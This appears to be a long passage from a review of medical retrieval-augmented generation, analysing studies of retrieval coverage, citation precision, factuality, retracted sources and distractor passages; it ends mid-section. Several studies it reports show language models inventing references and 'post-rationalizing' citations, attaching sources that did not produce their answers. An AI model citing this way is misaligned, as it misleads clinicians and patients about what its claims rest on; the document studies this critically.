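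Question type is confounded with corpus and baseline, however, because PubMedQA also has a perfectly matched corpus and the lowest baselines. The MIRAGE results can be used to isolate the effect of the corpus. With the same model, BioASQ questions and retriever, changing the corpus from StatPearls to PubMed raised accuracy by 29 points, more than the 23-point gap between the best and worst of the six unaided models on those questions. No such change of corpus had much effect on the exams. The model therefore matters more than the corpus for exam questions, but not for questions whose answers are in one particular body of literature.

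Retrieval can add little when a model already scores high without it. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 97.0% on the general-practice questions in the Swedish benchmark without retrieval. But a low starting score does not guarantee a large gain. On BioASQ in MIRAGE, GPT-4 scored 84.3% without retrieval and PMC-LLaMA scored 63.1%, yet retrieval removed about half of GPT-4's errors and only about 6% of PMC-LLaMA's. In the study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, retrieval generally lowered the exam scores of the three small models more than those of the two large ones. Li and Zhu's finding that gains grow with model size also contrasts with Kim and colleagues' results, where gains shrank as unaided accuracy rose.

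Retrieval usually makes little difference to scores on the exam questions, and a failure of the retriever would explain this as well as a failure of the generator. Xiong and colleagues could check their retriever only on PubMedQA and BioASQ, because the exam sets have no labels showing which passages contain the answer. For the exam questions, someone has to read the passages to determine which component failed.

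## Expert annotation that follows evidence from search to answer

Kim and colleagues had 18 medical annotators make 80,482 judgments across 200 medical questions. The annotators judged the passages a search returned, the passages that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B cited, and the answers the two models wrote with and without retrieval. Because the judgments are linked, the researchers could check whether the search found the evidence for a particular fact, whether the model cited that evidence, and whether the fact appeared in the answer.

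The study appeared in November 2025, and a revised version followed in December 2026. Most of the main figures changed by 0.2 points or less. The exception is the share of required facts that the search covered, which rose from 32.8% to 40.7%.

### The questions and the facts an answer needs

Half of the questions came from patients and half from MedBullets, a set of practice questions for the later stages of the US licensing exam. Each model answered every question once with retrieval and once without, giving 800 answers. The researchers searched with MedCPT and kept the top 16 passages. They chose these components after surveying 29 papers on medical RAG, in which MedCPT was the most common retriever and more than 65% of them used GPT models. The results therefore describe a typical system of that period, not necessarily the best one available.

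*K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) pairs patients' questions from conversations on K Health, an online clinic, with lists of statements that an answer must include. Six physicians wrote answers for lay readers, and another physician reviewed them. Six other doctors then split the answers into single facts, with GPT-4 suggesting how to divide the text, and agreed on which facts were "must-haves" that a patient had to be told. An answer about whether ringworm itches produced three must-haves and a fourth statement that was about ringworm but not about itching. For high blood pressure in people with diabetes, the must-have was that treatment includes either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB (two classes of drug) but never both. The optional drugs to combine with each were "nice to have".

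MedBullets has expert explanations but no such lists, so Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o split the explanations into statements and pick the essential ones. Manes and colleagues list an average of 4.4 must-have statements per answer, so 100 of their questions should account for about 440 of the roughly 1,925 statements in the study. That leaves nearly 1,500 for the exam questions, or about 15 each. GPT-4o, one of the two models under test, therefore chose roughly three quarters of the facts that the annotators looked for. A good answer to an exam question may not need all 15, since explanations in exam guides usually also cover why the other options are wrong.

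Nine medical students and graduates judged the passages and citations, and nine residents and fellows judged the answers. Of the residents and fellows, four were in ophthalmology, three in emergency medicine, one in dermatology and one in rehabilitation medicine. None was in internal medicine, which makes up a large part of the licensing exam.

### What the search found

An annotator counted a passage as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one must-have statement. Three measures build on that label:

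Precision@k = relevant passages among the top k / k

Coverage@k = must-have statements that at least one of the top k passages supports / all must-have statements

Miss@k = questions with no relevant passage in the top k / all questions

Suppose a system keeps four passages per question. The ringworm question has three must-have statements, and only the first and third passages support any of them. Precision is 2/4, but coverage is only 1/3 because both passages support the same statement. For a second question, none of the four passages supports a must-have statement, so precision and coverage are both zero. Averaged over the two questions, Precision@4 is 0.25, Coverage@4 is 0.17 and Miss@4 is 0.5.

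A passage counts as relevant even if it supports only part of a statement. For example, a passage that identifies Lexapro as escitalopram is relevant to the statement that escitalopram is sold as Lexapro and Cipralex. The label is stricter about other differences. A passage that advises people with diabetes to limit sweets does not support the statement that they should avoid them.

In the study, 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, or about 3.5 per question. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. About 15% of passages were relevant for exam questions, compared with 28% for patients' questions. Kim and colleagues attribute this gap to the long case descriptions in exam questions, whose incidental details can lead the retriever to irrelevant passages. The true difference in difficulty may be larger, because a passage could match any of about 15 statements for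 an exam question but only four or five for a patient's question.

The retriever also ranked passages poorly. The top-ranked passage was relevant for 37% of patients' questions and 18% of exam questions, an average of 27.5%. This is only slightly better than the 21.8% of passages that were relevant across all 16 ranks, so the retriever barely moved relevant passages to the top.

Together, the 16 passages supported 40.7% of the must-have statements. This limits s, the share of questions with sufficient evidence in the earlier formula. If each question counts equally in the average, at most 40.7% of questions had all their must-have statements supported. The real share is probably much lower, since many questions had only some of their statements supported. However, a model may be able to pick the right option on an exam with only a few of these statements, so s could be higher for multiple-choice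 accuracy.

Low coverage does not by itself show that the retriever was at fault, since some facts may not have been in the corpus. But the same researchers later found more relevant passages by rewriting the queries, so the corpus probably contained at least some of the missing evidence.

### Which passages the models cited

The generator chooses which passages to cite, and Kim and colleagues call this step the second bottleneck. Annotators matched every reference in the answers to the passages it came from. Precision here is the share of cited passages that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the model cited. GPT-4o had a precision of 41.3% and a recall of 48.5%. Llama had a similar precision, at 43.0%, but a lower recall, at 27.4%.

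Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant and 1.8 relevant passages per question, and Llama cited 1.6 and 1.2. But most of the passages they received were irrelevant, so citing at random would have given a precision of only 21.8%. Both models did about twice as well. GPT-4o cited nearly half of the relevant passages but only about a fifth of the irrelevant ones.

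Low recall can also be harmless, because when three passages contain the same fact, citing one of them is enough. In the first version of the study, coverage fell by "nearly 10%" when only cited passages counted, although the models had left out between half and three quarters of the relevant ones. Many of the omitted passages must have repeated facts that the cited passages already supported.

The prompt allowed the models to use references from outside the search results, provided that they listed their sources. About 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's came from outside the search. The researchers looked for these online and could not find 13.3% of GPT-4o's or 77.2% of Llama's. Many of the missing references had made-up titles, authors or journals. Untraceable references therefore made up about 1.4% of all GPT-4o's references and 29% of all Llama's, even though Llama had 16 real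 documents in its prompt.

### Answers with and without retrieval

With retrieval, the share of answers with no false statement fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The factuality of individual statements fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. The share of must-have statements in the answers hardly changed for GPT-4o (−0.4 points) but fell by 5.4 points for Llama.

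GPT-4o's 6-point drop amounts to 12 answers out of 200. Whether that could be chance depends on how many individual verdicts changed. In a standard test for paired results, the drop would be just significant at the 5% level if 21 answers got worse and 9 got better, but not if 26 got worse and 14 got better. The answers were generated with random sampling, so a fair number of verdicts would change even between two runs without retrieval. Llama's drop of two answers is no evidence of a change.

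The factuality judgments are also less reliable than the others. Kim and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of annotators with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. α was 0.926 for matching references to passages, 0.757 for relevance and 0.742 for completeness, but only 0.512 for factuality.

If 7% of statements were false, an agreement score of 0.512 would mean that two annotators disagreed about roughly 6% of statements, nearly as many as were false. The answers contained about 20 statements each, so the annotators would dispute more than one statement in an average answer. Since a single false statement fails a whole answer, the 68% and 62% depend heavily on who judged the statements.

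The researchers reply that the same annotator judged all four answers to a question, so comparisons between them remain reliable. This accounts for differences in strictness, because a strict annotator is equally strict about answers with and without retrieval, but it does not remove one-off mistakes, which matter when the effect is 12 answers. The safest reading is that retrieval did not improve factuality for either model and may have slightly reduced it for GPT-4o. The drop in completeness for Llama is better supported, because it is larger and the annotators agreed more.

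Accuracy on the full MedBullets set, which is scored without human judgment, fits this interpretation. It fell from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama.

### Tracing facts and errors back to passages

To find out where the losses came from, Kim and colleagues sorted the statements in the RAG answers by the kind of source cited. GPT-4o's statements were true 97.1% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2% when they cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%. The researchers conclude that Llama is more sensitive than GPT-4o to poor passages.

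That may be right, but the comparison is between different statements. When the search finds nothing useful, the topic is often obscure, and a model is more likely to be wrong about an obscure topic whatever it reads. The results for statements with references that the models supplied themselves, without a retrieved passage, suggest that something like this happened. Llama's statements of this kind were true 85.0% of the time, almost the same as its statements with irrelevant passages. The gap could therefore exist because relevant passages helped Llama or because they tended to come with easier topics. Irrelevant passages may have done no harm.

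The definition of relevance also makes irrelevant citations sound worse than they are. A passage counted as relevant if it contained a required fact, whether or not it supported the sentence that cited it. If an answer correctly mentions a side effect that is not among the required facts, and cites a passage that describes it, the passage supports the statement but counts as irrelevant. This is probably one reason why 95.2% of GPT-4o's statements with irrelevant citations were true.

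A citation also does not prove that the model used the passage. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a passage that seems to fit. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model did not rely on the cited source.

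Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of test with a stricter control. They copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, switched its citation in this way for 9% to 15% of its statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. None of these questions was specifically medical, and GPT-4o may behave differently, but the results are a reason not to assume that the cited passage caused the statement.

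Kim and colleagues' analysis of completeness avoids part of the problem because it tracks the same must-have statements with and without retrieval. The table shows the percentage of these statements that appeared in the answer, as reported in the first version of the study.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2 → 71.7 | 50.5 → 56.9 |
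| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3 → 60.6 | 57.2 → 56.0 |
| Not retrieved | 64.2 → 62.1 | 51.3 → 44.8 |

The last row is the most informative because the search had failed before the model generated its answer, so the model's output could not affect which statements fell into this group. Llama included 51.3% of these facts when it answered alone, but only 44.8% when it had 16 passages that did not mention them. It could evidently produce some of the facts without help but omitted them when given the passages. The longer prompt alone is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because Llama did not lose nearly as much on facts whose evidence was in the passages. GPT-4o's drop was only 2.1 points, which could partly be chance.

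The first two rows are harder to interpret because which row a fact belongs to depends on the model's own behavior. If a model is going to state a fact, it will usually try to cite a passage for it. Facts with cited evidence would then appear in the answers more often, and facts with uncited evidence less often, even if the passages had no influence on what the model wrote. The researchers suggest that other passages distracted the models from evidence they did not cite. The 4.7-point fall for GPT-4o is consistent with either explanation.

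### Four errors in detail

The researchers also read cases in which the RAG answer was less factual than the answer without retrieval. One was Llama's answer about poison ivy, for which the search had returned a 1992 film and a comic-book character, both named Poison Ivy. The model should have been able to reject both because the question asked about contagion between people.

GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest dose of ibuprofen. The retrieved passages were at least about the right drug, and several of the studies used that dose. A better search might have found a passage on dosing limits, but the generator made the false inference.

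In another case, GPT-4o without retrieval judged a level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin to be normal. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal because a passage gave an upper limit of 25, from a context that did not match the question. The fourth question was how long this year's flu usually lasts. Without retrieval, both models gave the duration of the illness. With retrieval, they gave the length of the flu season, probably because the passages discussed population trends.

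Kim and colleagues describe these as errors that start in retrieval and then impair the answer. But all four errors also required the model to rely on a passage that did not fit the question. The cases illustrate how the retriever and generator fail together, but not how often, because the researchers picked them from answers that retrieval had made worse.

### Which bottleneck is larger

The annotation shows that the search delivered little of the required evidence and that the models used that evidence imperfectly. Nourbakhsh and colleagues could only suggest the second problem as a possible explanation for their own results. The annotation does not directly show which problem matters more, but the completeness figures allow a rough estimate.

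In the first version of the study, the search missed the evidence for 67.2% of facts. Perfect retrieval would have found all of it. If the models had then cited that evidence and gained as much as they did on the facts in the top row of the table, GPT-4o would have recovered the 2.1 points lost on each missed fact and gained another 3.5. Its completeness would have risen by 0.672 × 5.6, or 3.8 points.

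GPT-4o included at most 71.7% of the facts that its retrieved passages supported, and these made up 32.8% of all facts. If the search stayed the same but the model stated every supported fact, it would gain at least 28.3 points on them. It would also recover 2.1 points on the remaining facts if it stopped dropping any of those.

| Estimated gain in completeness, in points | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
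|---|---|---|
| Perfect retrieval, same generator | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| Same retrieval, perfect use of the passages | 10.7 | 18.5 |

On this estimate, the generator has more room for improvement, although Kim and colleagues name retrieval first. The revised coverage of 40.7% would widen the gap, since it leaves fewer facts for a better search to find. The calculation overstates the gain from better retrieval because it assumes that the models would cite all the new evidence. It also overstates the gain from a better generator, because no sensible answer to an exam question states 15 separate facts, and the exam prompt asked only for an explanation and one option. But improving the generator would still help more than improving retrieval if the generator then stated only 85% of the supported facts.

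The estimate covers only completeness. Factuality can't be estimated the same way because the models' statements differed with and without retrieval. The estimate also applies to two models from 2024 that could already supply much of what the questions required. GPT-4o's answers included nearly two thirds of the must-have facts without any retrieved passages, so finding evidence for those facts could not add much. Better search would probably matter much more for questions about a guideline issued after GPT-4o's training.

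## Whether cited references support what the answers say

A clinician who opens a reference usually wants to know whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Kim and colleagues' annotators instead judged whether the cited passage contained a fact that the answer needed. Other studies have tested the references themselves.

A reference can fail because its source does not exist, does not support the statement, or supports it but is outdated, weak or retracted. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) turn these failures into three questions for the reader, and argue that citations as usually displayed often show only whether the source exists, and not always reliably.

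Retrieval affects the three failures differently. It can eliminate invented sources if the system accepts only citations to passages the search returned, because software can check each citation against those passages. It makes cited sources more likely to support the answer, since the model has their text in its prompt, but does not guarantee that they will. It can also introduce bad sources, because a search may return a sales page or a retracted trial that the model would not otherwise have used.

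### Invented references

Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, built a corpus of about 70,000 ophthalmology documents, nearly all journal abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 answer 100 questions from a public forum where ophthalmologists answer patients, with and without the ten best-matching documents for each question. Then they looked up the first three references in every answer.

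| References in the answers | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 (20.6%) | 151 (54.5%) |
| Real, but with minor errors in the details | 86 (34.1%) | 74 (26.7%) |
| Invented | 114 (45.2%) | 52 (18.8%) |
| Total | 252 | 277 |

Retrieval more than halved the number of invented references but left 52, because the prompt asked for references without restricting the model to the supplied documents. Only 173 of the 277 references came from the search, and GPT-3.5 produced the other 104 from memory. The retrieved documents all exist, so the invented references should all be among those 104. About half of the references from memory would then be invented, which is no better than the 45% without retrieval. Retrieval therefore helped by replacing remembered references with retrieved ones. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness in references from outside the search,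 especially in Llama's.

Ten health professionals (six medical students, three residents and a specialist) then rated the answers to 30 of the questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which answers had used retrieval. With retrieval, the rating for evidence attribution rose from 1.86 to 2.48. Accuracy fell from 3.52 to 3.23, a statistically significant drop (P = 0.035). Completeness also fell, from 3.47 to 3.27, but this change was not statistically significant (P = 0.18).

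The fall in accuracy is uncertain because these figures conflict with the paper's results by topic. With retrieval, accuracy was 3.41 for cataract, 3.39 for glaucoma and 3.35 for retina, all above the overall score of 3.23. Each topic had ten questions, so the overall score should be the average of the three, 3.38, which would halve the fall to 0.14 points. The same calculation reduces the fall in completeness from 0.20 to 0.06. Most of the loss in accuracy was on cataract questions, and accuracy on retina questions rose slightly. The improvement in attribution is about the same either way, although 2.5 out of 5 is still a poor score.

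Newer models also produce bad references when they work from memory, but these are harder to recognise. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, gave language models 36 scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases and told three of the models to cite a PubMed identifier, the number of a record in the database, for every claim. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Of its 577 identifiers, 34 (5.9%) did not exist, 455 (78.9%) belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 88 (15.3%) led to papers on neuromuscular disease. Even those 88 did not necessarily support the claims they were cited for.

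PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence and most of the numbers are in use, so even a randomly guessed identifier would usually belong to a real paper. The low rate of non-existent identifiers is therefore weak evidence that the citations are correct, and a reader has to check at least the title of each cited paper.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested a RAG system on the same scenarios, and its answers contained no verifiable citations. They conclude that traceable citations require a knowledge graph, a structured database that stores each fact with its source. But their RAG system received the passages without PubMed identifiers, so it had none to copy. The result shows that the software must pass each document's identifier to the model along with the text, not that ordinary RAG can't cite its sources.

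The paper's own graph-based system cited 203 identifiers, all real and all in the right field. GPT-4.1 compared 200 of the system's claims with the cited abstracts and found that the abstracts directly supported 53% of them and contradicted two. The rest cited abstracts on the right topic that did not state the claim. The paper's summary reports 99% "claim-support agreement", which counts every claim that the abstract did not contradict.

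### Real references that do not support the statement

SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, automatically checks whether the sources a model cites support its answers. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, the pipeline generates medical questions like those people ask on forums and collects a model's answers and sources. It splits each answer into single statements, and a language model then judges whether the answer's sources support each one. An early round covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

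To validate the judge, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of doctors. The judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the judge was roughly as reliable as one doctor, but not that it was more reliable, because a consensus removes some individual mistakes and so is easier to agree with than an individual. For example, suppose three doctors and the judge are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no verdicts, and make their mistakes independently. Two doctors will agree 82% of the time, while the judge will agree with the doctors' majority 88% of the time.

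In the early round, four of the five models invented a significant share of their sources, the exception being a version of GPT-4 that searched the web first. Every model gave answers that its sources did not fully support. In the published version, which covered seven models, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported, according to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

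GPT-4o is now an old model, and these tests let each system choose its own sources. A bad result could mean that the search found poor pages or that the model cited good pages for things they do not state. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) largely removed the first possibility. They generated 222 questions from specific sections of four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, ran the search once, and gave the same sections to 14 models. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked that the quotation was in the cited section, and a language model judged whether it supported the whole claim.

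| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation (%) | Claims the quotation fully supports (%) | Same, after a search for missing evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most models could copy text accurately, so invented quotations were rare except among the three weakest. The usual problem was that a claim included details its quotation did not support. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but did not mention when to start. Longer sentences are harder to support in full, and Claude Opus 5 wrote more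 of them than GPT-5.4, but it also scored lower than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

The last column shows the scores after another model searched the sections again for the missing evidence, which raised Claude Opus 5 from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the extra details therefore came from the guidelines, or at least agreed with them, and the model had quoted too little. (Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed low partly because the search covered only claims that already had a partly supporting quotation.) The retriever had supplied this evidence, so the failure lies with the generator, and it looks fairly easy to reduce. Telling the models that each quotation must support every point of the claim improved most of their scores, though a gap remained.

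These percentages are not comparable with SourceCheckup's, which measured support from a whole source rather than a short quotation. The last column is closer to SourceCheckup's measure. The test was also deliberately easy because the guidelines contained an answer to every question.

### Expert judgments at TREC

The largest recent set of expert judgments on biomedical citations comes from the BioGen track of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams receive the same questions and corpus and submit "runs", each the full set of answers from one version of a system. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The systems answered 30 questions that members of the public had sent to the National Library of Medicine. Each answer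 could have up to 250 words, with up to three citations per sentence from a corpus of 26.8 million PubMed abstracts.

Experts fully assessed 17 runs. The share of citations that supported their sentence ranged from 22.6% to 92.4% and averaged 63%. The runs at both ends used 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, so generator size does not explain this range. The lowest score came from a system using vector search. The same team's Llama model scored 29.4% with keyword search and 35.9% when a re-ranker reordered the results, so better retrieval alone raised support by 13 percentage points.

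That still left it far behind the best system, mainly because it cited relevant abstracts for statements they did not support. In the keyword run, experts judged 73.5% of the cited abstracts relevant to the question, but only 29.4% of the citations supported their sentences. In the best run, the figures were 97.4% and 92.4%. The overview does not separate the effects of prompts, search and citation method, so the remaining gap could come from any of these.

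A high support rate can also result from citing cautiously. The best run left about a quarter of its sentences without a supporting citation. A 70-billion-parameter Llama from the same team had a lower support rate, 79.0%, but supported 87.6% of its sentences with at least one citation. A reader who wants to check everything would probably prefer the larger model's answers.

BioGen's automatic scores greatly overstate how often a citation can be trusted. The organisers had a language model, Llama-3.3, assess the same runs as the experts, and it rated every run higher than they did. On average, it judged 89% of citations supportive, compared with the experts' 63%. For the keyword run, the figures were 77% and 29%. Gupta and colleagues describe the automatic and expert scores as following similar patterns, so the automatic scores may still be good enough for ranking systems. The 23 runs that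 teams submitted later have only automatic scores, so support rates of 90% or more among them are probably much too high.

Other automatic judges may be less lenient. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two annotators labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge about as well as with each other. However, both annotators had co-written the paper, and the judge had to read only a short quotation, which is easier than assessing a whole abstract.

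### Outdated, weak and retracted sources

A citation can pass all the tests above and still mislead because its source is unreliable. Web search makes this more likely. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 3,081 links that Microsoft Copilot cited in answers about dietary supplements. The researchers classed 72.7% of them as unverified sources, mainly blogs and other medical websites without oversight. The share of unreliable sources may be higher, since they counted supplement manufacturers' own websites as verified.

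Retracted papers are a clearer case. A journal retracts a paper when it can no longer vouch for the findings because of serious error or misconduct, but the text usually stays online and reads as convincingly as before. A language model can't detect a retraction from that text, and its training data may predate the notice. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, they answered that the article had not been retracted. They wrongly described at most 55 of 34,070 sound articles as retracted, but models that almost always answer "no" would be expected to make few such errors.

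Retrieval could solve this problem if the system checks each paper's current status before using it, since PubMed marks retracted papers. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots 93 questions, each based on a different retracted article about stem cells. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind each question, so DeepSeek may have failed to find the papers rather than recognised them as retracted. If so, a better retriever without a retraction check would make the answers worse.

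Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each article, they asked for a topic overview, relevant papers and a summary, then asked whether and why the article had been retracted. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, got all five answers right for eight of the 15 articles. In the topic overviews, the tools presented between two and eight of the articles without a warning.

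Of the nine tools, none of the three designed for research got all five answers right for any article. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools search databases that are not regularly updated with retractions. A hospital's RAG system would have the same problem if it indexed PubMed once and never refreshed the index. BioGen's corpus ends in late 2024, so it contains no notice of any retraction made in 2025. The study can't confirm that outdated databases explain the wrong answers, and a tool could also get an overview right by missing the retracted paper.

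A system could also look for evidence against a statement before making it. In another BioGen task, systems had to find abstracts that supported and abstracts that contradicted each of 194 sentences from answers that experts had prepared the year before. On the ten questions that experts assessed, the best system's precision on contradicting abstracts was only 8.3%. The answers had been carefully prepared, so there may have been few real contradictions to find. Even so, current systems seem much better at finding support for a statement than evidence against it.

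### Supported but false, true but unsupported

These failures explain why citation support and truth are separate properties. Yuan and colleagues similarly divide hallucinations into factuality errors and faithfulness errors, and an answer can contain either without the other.

A statement that faithfully summarises a retracted trial is supported by its source but may well be false. The same can happen when the source is sound but does not apply to the patient. In Kim and colleagues' prolactin example, the upper limit that misled GPT-4o was in the retrieved passage, so a judge who compared only the statement with its source could have marked it as supported. Zhang and colleagues note that a claim their own measure rates as fully supported may still be wrong if the guideline behind it is out of date. If citation support is the standard, these errors come from the corpus or the search, not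 the generator.

In the opposite case, a model gives a correct answer from memory but adds a citation that does not support it. One of the questions Gilson and colleagues used was whether restarting eye injections could restore vision lost to wet macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. GPT-3.5 without retrieval answered correctly, but one of its references did not exist and the others did not support the answer. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a possible mechanism from van Dort and Heuss (2026). They examined the internals of a RAG model and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. This fits with Wallat and colleagues' finding that models often answer from memory and add a matching passage afterwards.

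In BioGen, the run with the lowest citation support (22.6%) was among the best when judged only on its answers. It had the second-highest share of sentences that experts considered a required part of the answer (69.5%), and the experts found no harmful sentences in it. They judged 93% of its answers acceptable, although answers that only partially addressed the question also counted as acceptable.

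An accuracy score also counts an answer as a success for RAG when the retriever finds nothing useful and the model answers correctly from memory, even though the citations are useless. The failed search lowers the score only on questions the model could not have answered alone.

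## Experiments that supply the right evidence or add irrelevant passages

Researchers can separate the retriever's errors from the generator's by controlling which passages the model receives. If the model has sufficient evidence and still answers wrongly, the retriever did not cause the error. If it fails only after irrelevant passages are added, both components contributed, because a better retriever would have left those passages out and a better generator would have ignored them. False passages in the corpus complicate this, since even a retriever that ranks passages well can return them.

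### PubMedQA with evidence judged sufficient

Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran both tests on 100 PubMedQA questions for which a language model had judged that the PubMed abstracts from all four retrievers were sufficient. They then mixed 20 unrelated documents into the retrieved abstracts and ran the models again. The table shows accuracy (%) with BM25 as the retriever.

| Model | No retrieval | Evidence judged sufficient | Same, plus 20 unrelated documents |
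|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 58 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41 | 66 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 35 | 25 |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues take the limited gains in the middle column as a sign that using evidence is a major bottleneck. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so Qwen2.5-72B's 3-point drop is no evidence of harm, but Llama-3.1-70B's 25-point gain is far too large to be chance. That gain is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion because it shows that good retrieval can help a model a great deal.

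The conclusion rests mainly on the Qwen results, which look odd. Random guessing among "yes", "no" and "maybe" would score 33%, and always answering "yes" would score about 55% on the full PubMedQA test set. In MIRAGE, the much older GPT-3.5 scored 67.4% with retrieval, although nobody had checked that its passages were sufficient. It would be surprising if Qwen2.5-72B could not read a conclusion from an abstract.

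The prompt may be part of the explanation. The published template asks for a "clinically detailed" response without mentioning the three options, and the software cut answers off at 300 tokens. A model that discusses the evidence at length may therefore never give a verdict that can be scored. If that happened often, the scores reflected the format of the answers as well as the use of evidence.

The test also did not fully remove the retriever's influence. The smaller Llama scored 58% with BM25 and 44% with MedCPT, and the larger one scored 66% and 54%, although the judge had rated both sets of abstracts sufficient. Chance may explain some of the difference. Otherwise, either the abstracts were rated too generously or the less useful ones in each set affected the answers.

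Taken at face value, the Qwen scores mean no retriever could help those models on these questions. With sufficient evidence, Llama-3.1-70B answered 25 more questions correctly but still got 34 wrong, so neither the retriever nor the generator is clearly the main problem. The study did not directly measure whether models used the evidence, so some correct answers may have come from memory.

### Twenty unrelated documents

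With the unrelated documents added, every model scored below its no-retrieval baseline with every retriever. The average over all 20 combinations was 28%, which is lower than random guessing. If the models had only failed to find the evidence, they should have scored about 40%, as they did without retrieval. The lower scores suggest that the models gave different kinds of answers. Counting the answers by type would show whether they answered "maybe" more often, which is seldom right in PubMedQA, or gave no clear answer.

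The noise was also heavier than usual. The 20 unrelated documents would make up about four fifths of the text if added to the study's usual five, and no normal search returns that many unrelated documents. Kim and colleagues' conventional system had a similar share of irrelevant passages, but a search had picked those because they resembled the question.

Prompt length alone is unlikely to explain the drop from 66% to 26%, since Llama-3.1-70B did best on exam questions with 25 or more retrieved passages. The result shows that these models can fail badly on cluttered prompts, but it is a poor estimate of how much irrelevant passages hurt performance in practice.

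### Rare cases with the source report supplied

Retrieval mattered more in a test on newer models. For *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 639 questions from published case reports about patients for whom standard guidelines were not enough. Each question describes a patient and asks for the next step, and the reference answer is what the doctors in the report did. The researchers changed details such as age, reworded the text and added unrelated conditions so that the questions would not simply match the reports. The corpus contained 53,617 case reports, including the sources of the questions.

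OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 56% of the questions correctly on its own and up to about 82% with retrieved reports. Retrieval therefore added up to about 26 points, leaving about 18 that better search and generation combined could still add. Most of the 15 retrievers ranked the right report first for fewer than half of the questions.

When Lee and colleagues supplied the source report directly, the models still made many errors. A language model sorted these errors by type, with some manual checks. For GPT-5.2 and three other general-purpose models, from Anthropic and Google, more than 40% of the errors came from doing a different task than the question asked for, such as listing several treatments or adding later steps. For Google's medical model MedGemma, 35% of errors came mainly from failing to extract or use the answer in the report.

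The retriever cannot have caused any of these errors, but some may not be medical mistakes. The grader marked an answer wrong if it included the correct step without making it the main recommendation. A case report describes what one team did, and another treatment might have been acceptable. GPT-5.2 extracted the questions and graded the answers, which could favour its own responses, although physicians agreed with its grading in 93 of the 100 cases they checked.

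### Documents with altered doses

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested what models do when a document contradicts the answer they would give without it. The researchers collected about 1,300 questions in six subjects, including 249 on drug doses from the clinical reference UpToDate. Six models answered each question without a document, with the correct document, and with versions of that document in which the researchers had changed the answer. For doses, they multiplied the correct figure by ten factors between 0.1 and 10.

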